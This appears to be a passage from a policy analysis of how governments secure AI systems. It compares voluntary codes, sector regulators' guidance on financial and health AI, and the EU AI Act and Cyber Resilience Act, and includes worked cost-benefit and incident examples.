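A simple calculation shows why two careful governments might choose differently. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a security mandate would cover 1,000 firms and cost each of them £50,000 a year. A serious breach at one firm does £10 million of damage, counting the harm to everyone. The mandate would reduce the chance of a breach by 40%. If *p* is the yearly chance of a breach without the mandate, the expected benefit per firm is:

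*p* × 0.4 × £10 million = *p* × £4 million

The mandate breaks even when the expected benefit per firm equals £50,000, which happens when *p* is 1.25%. A government that believes *p* is 2% expects a benefit of £80,000 per firm, or a net gain of £30 million a year across all 1,000 firms. If another government believes *p* is 1%, it expects a benefit of only £40,000 per firm and a net loss of £10 million a year.

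The example also shows the externality. Suppose the firm bears only £3 million of the £10 million. Even if the chance of a breach is 2%, the security measures save the firm £24,000 a year and cost it £50,000. A firm that considers only its own losses will not adopt them voluntarily, although they would save society £80,000 a year. A voluntary code might still persuade the firm if customers could recognise secure firms and rewarded them.

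The governments could try to settle their disagreement by counting breaches, but they would need a lot of data. If only 50 firms reported honestly for a year and breaches occurred independently, a 1% chance of a breach at each firm would leave a 61% probability that none had one. With a 2% chance, the probability would still be 36%. The governments would therefore learn very little from a year without a reported breach. A duty to report breaches costs much less than a full security mandate and could be worth imposing first for the information alone.

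The mandate's effect is just as uncertain. If it reduced breaches by 20% instead of 40%, the break-even chance would double to 2.5%, and even the more worried government would expect a loss. Evidence on how well AI defences work in practice is scarce, so a real government would have little basis for choosing between the 20% and 40% figures.

Changing which firms the mandate covers can matter more than either estimate. Suppose now that a breach at one of the 100 largest firms does £82 million of damage, and a breach at one of the other 900 does £2 million. The average is still £10 million. With the original 40% reduction, the net yearly results are:

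| Yearly chance of a breach | All 1,000 firms | Only the 100 largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £10 million loss | £27.8 million gain |
| 2% | £30 million gain | £60.6 million gain |

Both governments should now prefer a mandate for the largest firms alone, although they still disagree about the risk. Large firms would probably have to spend more than £50,000 each, but even at a 1% chance of a breach, the benefits would exceed the cost until it reached £328,000 per firm per year.

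## Voluntary codes and company commitments

Few governments legally require anything of AI developers, even the largest ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incidents in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. Most of these governments rely on persuasion to influence developers.

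### How a code can work without penalties

A company is not fined for ignoring a voluntary code, so it needs another reason to comply. In its 2024 consultation, the UK government hoped that customers would provide that reason once they knew from a code what to expect and testing firms could check products against a standard.

A hospital buying a diagnostic system can require bidders to follow a voluntary code and put that promise in the contract. Its staff then don't have to write their own security questions, which helps if they don't know what to ask. The hospital can't enforce the code itself, but it can sue a supplier that breaks the contract. If enough large buyers do the same, a developer that ignores the code starts to lose sales. Schwab and colleagues cite practitioners who expect voluntary commitments to become, in this way, market expectations that function like regulation.

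Buyers are probably the weakest part of this plan. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, found that only 15% of British businesses reviewed the cyber risks posed by their immediate suppliers. The figure was 48% among large businesses, so developers that sell to large businesses are more likely to face pressure from customers than those that sell to small ones.

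The prospect of a law gives companies another reason to follow a voluntary code. A company that expects a law may prepare early, and an industry that wants to avoid one has an interest in making the code succeed. The British government said that it would monitor uptake of its AI code and work with interested parties to determine whether regulation was needed. techUK asked how officials would measure uptake and when they would decide. In its answer to respondents who wanted a law, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave no date or level of uptake at which it would reconsider, which makes the prospect of a law easy to ignore.

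### What the British code contains

The code that the UK government published in January 2025 has 13 principles. It gives tasks to developers, system operators and data custodians. Data custodians control access to a system's data and are responsible for the data's integrity. An organisation can have several roles at once. For example, a bank that builds a chatbot and runs it on its own website is both a developer and a system operator.

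*The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that an organisation that chooses to comply with the code must meet every "shall" provision. The choice between "shall" and "should" therefore matters even in a voluntary text, because a customer who asks for compliance gets only the "shall" provisions.

Under provision 6.4, developers and operators shall publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities. A researcher who discovers that a chatbot reveals other users' conversations can find whom to contact in the policy. Anyone can check a company's website for this policy.

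Provision 8.2 covers training data from public sources, which an attacker may have poisoned. Developers shall document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. The code also recommends recording each web page's address and the time they copied it. If someone later reports that attackers planted malicious text on a website in March, the developer can check whether it copied those pages after the attack. The records don't prevent poisoning, and an outsider usually can't tell whether a developer keeps them.

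Under Provision 9.2.1, which is only a recommendation, developers and operators "should use independent security testers" with skills relevant to their systems. The code requires them to test a system before releasing or deploying it, but their own staff can do all the testing.

The code is less specific about model weights. Under the code, developers shall put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential. A frontier developer and a small firm can both claim to have done so, and the code gives a buyer little help in judging whether either claim is true.

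The government loosened some of the draft's requirements after the consultation and tightened others. The draft would have required developers to validate that public training data would not compromise their security. The final version requires them to document such data, although they must still check training data in general. It also requires "regular" reviews of staff training material instead of one every six months. But the government made guidance for users about a system's limitations a requirement rather than a recommendation, and it added a principle on the secure disposal of models and data.

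Respondents had also wanted more detail. Only 45% thought the draft had enough detail to improve security, while 32% thought it did not and the rest didn't know. The department still called this 45% a majority. It did not want a more prescriptive code, so it commissioned a separate implementation guide, mainly to help small and medium-sized organisations.

Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs, 62% expected financial or other effects from implementing the code, but very few gave figures. The department could therefore hardly use the responses to test its belief that good security would cost less than a successful attack. techUK (2024) reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code.

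### From British code to European standard

The government took the code to ETSI, an industry-led standards body, partly because its process is usually fast and its standards are free. ETSI published the first resulting document, a technical specification called TS 104 223, in April 2025 (ETSI, 2025). It kept the code's 13 principles and expanded them into 72 items that an organisation can track separately.

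ETSI then turned the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which needed the approval of national standards bodies. They voted to approve it, according to TelecomTV's *ETSI releases world-leading standard for securing AI*. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements* reported that ETSI announced the standard on 15 January 2026. The move from the British code to a European standard took just under a year.

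The European standard EN 304 223 is in use but remains voluntary. For some European standards, regulators presume that a company meeting the standard also meets a related law. This doesn't seem to apply to EN 304 223. The Estonian catalogue entry for the standard's national edition, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. A company selling AI in Europe can use the standard to reassure customers, but meeting it may not satisfy the AI Act.

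The British government had promised to update its code to match the standard. In July 2026, DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) said this would happen "shortly". British companies therefore had two official texts to choose from for at least six months.

### Singapore, the United States and Japan

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024. They are mainly for system owners, while the British code divides the work between developers, operators and data custodians. An owner starts with a risk assessment and then chooses measures for each stage from planning to disposal. A companion guide, which the agency compiled with help from industry, describes possible measures. This approach is flexible, but two owners can follow the same guidelines and end up with very different protections, which makes them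 harder for customers to compare.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists security among the qualities of a trustworthy system, along with safety, privacy, fairness and others. It divides risk management into four functions: setting up responsibilities and policies ("govern"), identifying the risks of a particular system ("map"), assessing them ("measure") and deciding what to do about them ("manage"). NIST does not set a pass mark, so a company can follow the framework carefully and still accept a high level of risk.

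NIST also writes profiles, which apply a general framework to a particular technology or problem. It published one for generative AI in July 2024. In December 2025 it issued a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which treats protecting AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attackers who use AI as separate problems. A voluntary framework can gain some legal effect without becoming compulsory. For example, a company accused of violating a Texas law in force since January 2026 may be able to defend itself by showing that it substantially complied with the generative AI profile.

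Japan's economy and communications ministries issued joint AI guidelines for business in April 2024. They are for developers, providers and business users, and security is one of their ten principles. Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it contains no fines. Under the law, businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful cases and advise companies.

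Japanese officials have some influence over companies even without penalties. Ministries have long used "administrative guidance", requests that companies have no legal duty to follow. A company may comply because it will need the same ministry's goodwill later, perhaps for a licence or a subsidy. Japanese law forbids officials to punish a company for refusing, but the company may doubt that the law would protect it in practice.

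The Japanese state is also a large customer. In May 2025 its Digital Agency issued a guideline for ministries that buy generative AI, with checks for officials to make before signing a contract. A supplier that fails them can lose the sale without breaking any law. These are good reasons to expect companies to comply, but they don't measure how many do. They probably affect foreign developers less, because many sell little to the Japanese government and need few favours from its ministries.

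### Whether companies follow the codes

The government's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (DSIT, 2024) interviewed 350 businesses a year before the code came out, so it provides a baseline but no evidence of uptake. At most 40% of the 239 businesses already using AI had AI-specific security practices. These figures are rough, because only 3% of the businesses called took part and the sample had too many medium and large firms to represent British business as a whole.

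In the official survey published in April 2026, which used a representative sample, about 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Of these, 24% had practices for managing its security risks. A third had no plans to introduce any, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The 24% figure does not show that practices have become rarer since 2024, because it includes businesses that were only considering AI. Neither it nor the 2024 figure measures how many businesses follow the code.

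The code is much better known among companies that sell AI security. Of the 50 surveyed for DSIT's market study between November 2025 and January 2026, 92% knew of the code, and half said they used it when creating or selling services before interviewers had brought it up. Those who knew of the code or the standard rated its likely influence on their services from 1 to 10. The average was 6.1 and the most common answer was 5. Some said it mainly confirmed what they were already doing.

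These companies have an interest in the answers, since a widely used code would bring them customers. More of them said that client demand would help them expand their services (70%) than said that legislation would (51%). Their familiarity with the code suggests that a developer who wants to comply could find help, but it doesn't show that many developers want to.

There is more evidence on the largest developers, because outside researchers have graded their public commitments. In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a company could score badly and still have done what it promised. The researchers graded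 only the written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. For its December 2025 index, a panel of experts considered published information and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, received a D or D−. The index is useful for comparing companies, but a D does not mean that a company broke a particular promise. The index covers many subjects outside the commitments, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original Seoul signatories.

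A third assessment is closer to AI security, although it covers earlier promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, however, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

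A company that guards its weights carefully but doesn't disclose how could still score zero. Secrecy can be legitimate, since a detailed description of the defences might help a thief. But a promise that outsiders can't check gives customers and governments little reassurance. An independent auditor could inspect the defences confidentially and publish only a conclusion, but neither the 2023 promises nor the Seoul commitments require companies to allow such an audit.

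### Consumer devices: from a code to a law

Britain took five and a half years to go from a voluntary code to an enforced law for internet-connected consumer products such as cameras, speakers and toys. The government began working on their security more seriously in 2016, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The UK PSTI Act Comes into Effect*, and published a code with 13 guidelines in October 2018. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and enforcement began on 29 April 2024, according to *New product security regime for smart devices* (2024), an advice page for businesses in Northern Ireland.

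The best evidence on uptake during this period concerns the guideline that manufacturers should publish a way to report vulnerabilities. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, had researchers check companies' websites every year. About 10% of the manufacturers had a reporting policy in 2018 and about 22% in 2021. Some of the increase may have been due to the code, but most manufacturers still had no policy, although writing one is among the cheapest things a company can do for security. It seems unlikely that they were doing much better on the expensive guidelines.

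Shoppers also could not reward secure products, another sign that the voluntary approach was failing. A customer comparing two cameras could see their prices but not how long each manufacturer would provide security updates. The later law aimed partly to apply a consistent standard so that consumers would learn what to ask for. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* concluded that the voluntary guidelines had been ineffective.

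This verdict is too harsh, because the code helped make the law workable. Officials turned only three of its 13 guidelines into legal duties, choosing ones that are relatively easy to check: no universal default passwords, a published way to report vulnerabilities, and a stated minimum period for security updates. Manufacturers had had years to get used to all three. ETSI had also developed the code into a standard for consumer devices, EN 303 645, and products that meet it are presumed to comply with the law, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. Manufacturers declare their own compliance and do not need an outside test. If Parliament had legislated in 2018, it would have had to invent much of this and might have chosen worse requirements.

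However, people bought millions of insecure devices while the government waited. The wait may not have needed to be so long, since ETSI published EN 303 645 in 2020, almost four years before enforcement began.

The law has more force than the code. A company that breaks it can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The law also applies to importers and retailers, which matters because, as the NCSC points out, most smart devices come from abroad. It is much easier to enforce the law against an importer in Britain than against a manufacturer overseas.

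There is little sign so far that the regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), has formally used these powers. Its published lists of enforcement actions for October 2024 to September 2025 had no heading for device security. Between October 2025 and March 2026, OPSS acted against a network cable, but over fire safety.

The lack of published actions does not prove that companies can ignore the law. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *OPSS Delivery Report 2025-2026*, the regulator resolved more than 14,000 cases of all kinds in 2025–26, mostly through advice and support. Some may have involved connected devices, but nobody can yet cite a large fine as the reason manufacturers comply. Australia also replaced its voluntary code for consumer devices with mandatory standards in March 2026, according to MinterEllison's *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*.

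The British AI code could become law as the device code did, but only some of its provisions are ready for that. Provision 6.4, on publishing a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, is almost the same as one of the three device duties. Officials could count how many AI developers have such a policy each year, as the IoT Security Foundation did for devices, and decide in advance what result would lead to legislation. It would be much harder to legislate for "proportionate protections" for model weights, because a regulator would have to go inside the company to find out how well it guards them, whereas it can check a device's default password by buying the product.

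## Rules set by sector regulators

A bank supervisor already has the power to license banks, inspect them, and receive reports when something serious goes wrong. It can tell them to protect their AI systems better without waiting for a new statute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain relies on existing sector regulators and that American agencies similarly use powers from older laws.

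### How a supervisor's guidance gets its force

A central bank might advise lenders to control who can alter the models that approve loans. The advice itself carries no penalty, but at the next inspection the supervisor can ask what a lender has done. A lender that has done nothing may appear to manage its risks badly, which existing rules already forbid. The supervisor can enforce those rules with fines, restrictions on business or, at worst, the loss of a licence. The guidance mainly changes what a lender has to do to satisfy those rules.

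Schwab and colleagues found that governing AI sector by sector is common in the twenty middle powers they studied. Of the 101 policy documents in their sample, 25 covered a single sector, and these contained about a quarter of all the provisions. Ten of the jurisdictions had no sector documents. Financial services had the most provisions of any sector, with 21 in five documents. None of the five was a statute, but they contained 15 of the 55 provisions in the whole sample that the researchers classed as enforceable soft law.

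The legal basis varied by country. Israel's document came under its rules on money laundering, the UAE's under consumer protection and Britain's under operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep running through a disruption. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the existing relationship between supervisor and firm probably matters more than a document's legal basis.

The figure of 15 reflects the powers financial supervisors have, not how often they use them. The provisions cover AI risks in general, and only some concern security.

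### Britain: old rules, new threat

On 15 May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience for regulated firms and financial market infrastructures, such as payment systems. They judged that current frontier models can do more in cyber operations than a skilled practitioner, faster and more cheaply.

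Boards should understand the threat well enough to set strategy and budgets, including for old systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should fix more vulnerabilities and fix them faster, keep track of outside software, including open-source components, and limit what an attacker can reach. They should also consider automated defences that can keep pace with automated attacks.

Most of this advice concerns attacks made with AI. Better access controls would also protect a bank's own models, but a bank could follow all of the advice without checking whether someone had poisoned its lending model's training data.

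The authorities explain at the end of the statement that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) still saw it as a clear signal of how the FCA wants firms to apply the existing rules. A bank that ignores the statement breaks no new duty, but if criminals then get in through software it should have patched, the authorities can act under the operational resilience rules, and the bank would struggle to argue that it had not been warned.

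### South Korea: discretionary principles

South Korea's Financial Services Commission deals more directly with firms' own use of AI. The revised guidelines it announced in June apply to all financial companies, including fintech businesses, from 22 June (FSC, 2026). According to MLex's *South Korea revises finance-sector AI guidelines to reflect new risks* (2026), they also address non-financial businesses whose AI may affect financial transactions, so the commission is trying to influence some companies it does not usually regulate.

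Security is one of seven principles. A company should have security standards before it uses AI, and keep examining and improving them. The Financial Security Institute is providing a separate guidebook with the details.

Each company decides how far to apply the principles, based on its staff and equipment, its use of AI, and the risk of the service. Schwab and colleagues also found that, under the guidelines, a company should immediately tell the supervisor about an AI incident that could grow into a risk to the financial system, even if the incident has not happened yet. But the guidelines set no deadline in hours or days and no penalty for failing to report. Libatique (2026) reported in *FSC sets human accountability standards for financial sector AI* that binding rules were under consideration.

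Discretion may not be enough. South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service surveyed 118 financial companies before drafting its own guidance, and about 85% had no AI ethics principles or risk management standards, according to Digital Today. Only five banks, four insurers and one securities firm had a body to make decisions about AI.

A supervisor can also encourage security work by waiving penalties. MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on responding to AI-related financial cyber threats* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the commission approved immunity for IT outages that occur while firms are testing AI security or installing security patches. A bank that expects to be punished for every outage has a reason to delay patching. A ministry that publishes a voluntary code can't remove this obstacle, because it has no penalty to waive.

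### India: from a committee to the central bank

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, appointed a committee on AI in finance in December 2024. RBI (2025) published the committee's report, known as FREE-AI, the following August. The committee wanted firms to attack their own medium-risk and high-risk AI systems at least twice a year to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. It also suggested adding model poisoning and adversarial attacks to the risk assessments that banks already have to make under a 2016 cybersecurity framework.

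The committee proposed unusually lenient penalties. A firm would always have to compensate customers for their losses. But if it had tested and audited its systems and reported incidents openly, the supervisor would not automatically use its full powers against it after a first failure. The committee worried that firms would otherwise hide their failures or use AI too timidly. Firms would lose this leniency if they committed repeated breaches, were grossly negligent or failed to fix known problems.

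The report's provisions were advice to the central bank and to firms, so a bank could ignore them without consequence. Schwab and colleagues therefore counted none of them as enforceable.

India's position changed on 3 December 2026, when the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued guidance on the risks of models, including AI models. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*, the guidance applies to banks, other lenders and credit information companies. These firms remain accountable for the results of models they buy, and should arrange independent validation even if the supplier has certified them.

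The June draft, RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), was more specific about security than the British or Korean texts. Under the draft, firms should control who can use or modify an AI model. If customers can interact with the model, firms should defend it against prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that makes the model disregard its instructions. Firms should also be able to switch the model off.

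The RBI's draft uses "should" where a statute would use "must", and it sets no penalties. But the RBI supervises these firms, so its draft is much harder to ignore than a committee's report. The RBI did not need a new statute, but the process was not quick, since it had published an earlier draft in 2024.

### The United Arab Emirates: a note that may cost a licence

The Central Bank of the UAE issued a guidance note in February 2026 for the financial institutions it licenses. The note's stated purpose is consumer protection and the responsible use of AI (CBUAE, 2026), and security is a fairly small part of it. Gulf News' *8 ways new AI rules will change how you bank* lists safeguards against unauthorised access to personal data and the principle that a bank remains responsible when a supplier provides the AI.

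Lawyers agree that the note is not binding. Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* adds that it still sets clear regulatory expectations. An expert who reviewed the UAE entries for Schwab and colleagues thought the note works as hard law in practice, because an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence.

That is one expert's judgement. Withdrawing a licence would be a drastic response to poor controls on a chatbot, and a supervisor would probably start with something milder. Still, a bank has little to gain by testing how much the supervisor will tolerate. The note's main weakness is that the central bank may not learn of a failure until an inspection or a customer's complaint, since Schwab and colleagues found no duty anywhere in the UAE to report serious AI incidents.

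### Singapore's health guidance: closer to the model, with less force

Financial guidance mostly concerns systems that a bank is already running. According to Schwab and colleagues, three provisions in the 2026 guidance from Singapore's health ministry and Health Sciences Authority deal with an earlier step, evaluating the general-purpose model itself.

Evaluating the underlying model has a clear advantage in medicine. If several hospitals use products built on the same model, one good evaluation could find a weakness that may affect them all, before any hospital has to find it. But none of the three provisions is enforceable, and a health authority has much less power over the company that trained a general model than over the maker of a medical device that uses it.

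Schwab and colleagues found only one other sector provision that focuses evaluation on the model itself. It appears in a paper by Britain's competition authority and is also unenforceable. All the enforceable sector provisions concern systems in use inside a supervised organisation.

### Reaching the developer through a contract

A financial supervisor can try to work around this limit by telling banks what to demand from their suppliers. Under the Indian draft, a contract for an outside model should give the bank enough technical documentation to validate it, and give both the bank and its supervisor audit rights. If the supplier won't disclose enough, the bank should deal with the resulting risk, for example by limiting its use of the model.

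A large commercial bank may be able to get such terms. But the guidance also covers rural cooperative banks, which are very unlikely to be able to negotiate an audit of a frontier developer. A bank that can't would have to use the model less or accept more risk. The developer might agree to audits if enough banks refused to use its model, but it has customers in every industry, and Indian finance may be too small a market to make it change its practices.

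### A failure that triggers no report

Supervisors also depend on firms to tell them about failures. Many sector rules have firms report AI incidents through systems that governments built for other problems, such as fraud, service outages or leaks of personal data. This saves time, because firms already know whom to contact. But Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI failure may cause serious harm without meeting any of the existing criteria for reporting.

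In a hypothetical example, a bank receives 10,000 loan applications from small businesses each month, and a supplier's model refuses 30% of them. A competitor that wants the bank's customers in one town plants false repayment records in the data the supplier uses to update the model. After the update, the model classifies sound businesses in the town as bad risks, and refusals there rise from 120 to 280 of the 400 applications each month.

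The model still answers every application on time, so there is no outage to report. No personal data has leaked, and the bank has not paid money to a criminal or seen a suspicious transaction. The Korean guidelines call for a report if an AI incident could threaten the financial system, but 160 wrongful refusals a month in one town would be very unlikely to do that. Even if the bank discovers the problem, none of these triggers requires it to tell its supervisor.

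The bank may well not discover the wrongful refusals. Its overall refusal rate rises only from 30% to 31.6%, which staff could easily take for normal variation. The FREE-AI committee recognised that a model can keep running without warning while its results get worse, and suggested that people check a sample of decisions, perhaps 1%. Here, a 1% sample would be 100 decisions a month. It would contain 1.6 of the wrongful refusals on average, and none in about one month in five. If staff instead checked 50 applications from the affected town, they could expect to find 20, but they would need a reason to look there.

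Some authorities have adapted the old reporting triggers. Israel's money-laundering authority tells firms to report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion. India's computer emergency team includes AI-assisted exploitation among the events that organisations should report within six hours. Both changes should help with criminals who use AI, but neither would require a report about the loan model.

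The FREE-AI committee's proposal would come closer. Its definition of an AI incident includes any malfunction that might cause harm, and its sample form has fields for what the model should have done, what it did instead, and whether a supplier was involved. But this reporting system was only a recommendation. Under the RBI's June draft, a bank would report models that exceed its risk limits to a committee of its own board, and would not be required to report them to the central bank.

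The supplier may also have sold the same update to ten banks. If each had a similar number of customers in the town, the model would wrongly refuse 1,600 applications a month across them, but each bank would see only its own small rise. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions responsible for combining such reports across developers and models. A financial supervisor oversees all ten banks and would be well placed to notice the pattern, but only if the banks had a reason to report their rises.

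## Binding law in the European Union

The European Union (EU) regulates developers of general-purpose models directly, whereas a bank supervisor can usually influence them only through the banks that use their models. The EU also imposes security duties on companies that build AI for sensitive uses and on manufacturers of connected products. These duties come from two laws passed in 2024, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.

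### Who must secure what

| Provision | Security duty | Who bears it | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | An appropriate level of cybersecurity for a high-risk AI system throughout its life | The provider, usually the company that developed the system | Mostly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| AI Act, Article 55 | An adequate level of cybersecurity for a general-purpose model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure | The provider of the model | The European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
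| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design of a product with digital elements, and repair of vulnerabilities after sale | Mainly the manufacturer, with lesser duties for importers and distributors | National authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover |

The AI Act limits fines for most violations to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems face the lower figure. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion.

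A system is high-risk if it is intended for a listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. Article 15 requires the provider to make a high-risk system resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. The article lists poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It is less specific about defences. For example, the maker of a hospital's diagnostic system must take measures against poisoning "where appropriate", but the article does not specify how much poisoning the system must withstand.

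Article 55 of the AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the law identifies mainly by training compute. Their providers must run tests that include attacks on the models, reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply to any provider that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets general security requirements for products with digital elements, which are hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, such as a smart speaker with an AI assistant. A manufacturer may not sell the speaker with a known vulnerability that attackers can exploit, and must normally supply security updates for at least five years. The law does not cover medical devices and cars because they have their own rules. It probably does not cover most chatbots that people use only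 through a website.

Some connected products are also high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that such a product can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, if its declaration of conformity covers them. The manufacturer then doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. But this protects users only if the manufacturer's risk assessment includes attacks such as data poisoning, which ordinary product tests don't cover.

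### How a standard can settle what "appropriate" means

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to address poisoned training data where appropriate. The article doesn't specify how many records to check or which tests to run, so the company's engineers must decide. An inspector who disagrees with their choices can cite little in the article to support an objection.

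The EU's usual solution is a harmonised standard. The Commission asks a European standards body to turn the legal requirement into technical ones. Experts, many of them from industry, draft the text. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company can use another method, but it has to show that the method satisfies the law.

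For the recruitment software, a standard might require a record of every data source, a test with deliberately corrupted records, and a limit on how far the rankings may shift in that test. An inspector could check all three, but the company would usually do the assessment itself, because biometric systems, such as face recognition, are currently the only listed use that can require an outside assessor.

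Missing standards can raise a product manufacturer's costs. Some EU product laws allow manufacturers to assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendment, the manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can do this only if it has also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Otherwise, it would have to pay for an outside assessment.

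### Model weights: from article to evidence

For general-purpose models, the EU has relied on a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and civil society. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta.

Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than meeting a harmonised standard would. The preamble to the 2026 amendment confirms that codes grant no presumption of conformity, and the amendment removed the Commission's power to approve them by a formal legal act. But according to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and must answer them in more detail.

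The code sets out how developers should protect model weights, which Article 55 does not mention. A developer first sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The developer then commits to keeping a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, controlling who can copy them, and setting up alerts for copying to devices it does not manage. It also commits to encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, and to limiting physical access to the data centres.

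By the time it releases the model in the EU, the developer also sends the AI Office a report on the model. The report describes the security goal and the measures, and explains why the developer thinks the measures are enough. The developer keeps further records that the AI Office can request.

The code's measures on registers and alerts are easier to check than Article 55's requirement for "adequate" security. In a hypothetical case, a developer's register lists 40 machines that hold the weights of an unreleased model. The AI Office requests the access logs and finds a copy on a 41st machine, which an engineer set up for a test and forgot. The register is wrong, and if nobody received an alert when the engineer made the copy, the alerts failed too. The AI Office can establish both failures without deciding how much security is adequate. It would still have to show that they breached Article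 55, because the code is not law.

The code gives developers considerable choice. It does not expressly require a developer's security goal to include protection against foreign intelligence services, which are probably the most capable thieves. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A model is also exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but the measures will cover fewer models as open-weight models improve.

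### Why the high-risk rules were late

In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the high-risk rules by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act.

In September 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, still opposed a delay but stressed that standards had to be ready and national authorities in place (Bertuzzi, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, 2025). Two months later, the Commission proposed a delay that would depend on when the standards were ready. The final law has fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk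 rules would have begun to apply.

The rules for listed uses, such as recruitment, moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Companies can plan for fixed dates. A delay tied to the standards would also have given companies with experts on the drafting committees a reason to work slowly.

In the amendment's preamble, the European Union attributed the delay to standards and national authorities not being ready in time. The choice of which rules to delay supports this explanation. Companies had also wanted a pause for general-purpose models, but the rules for those models already had a code of practice, and they kept their dates. Industry pressure probably contributed to the decision to change the law, since the Commission could have kept the dates and enforced the rules leniently at first.

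Other changes went further than the delay in standards required. Legislators moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. By August 2027, it must also decide where other product laws protect people well enough to replace particular duties in the AI Act, which could include those in Article 15.

The delay also affects products sold after the new dates. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A medical device maker could therefore launch a diagnostic system in July 2028 and sell it for years without complying with Article 15. The maker would also have a reason to put off significant design changes, including those that would make the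 system more secure.

### What applies in December 2026

| Rule | Applies from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | The AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15, listed uses | 2 December 2027 | Not yet in application |
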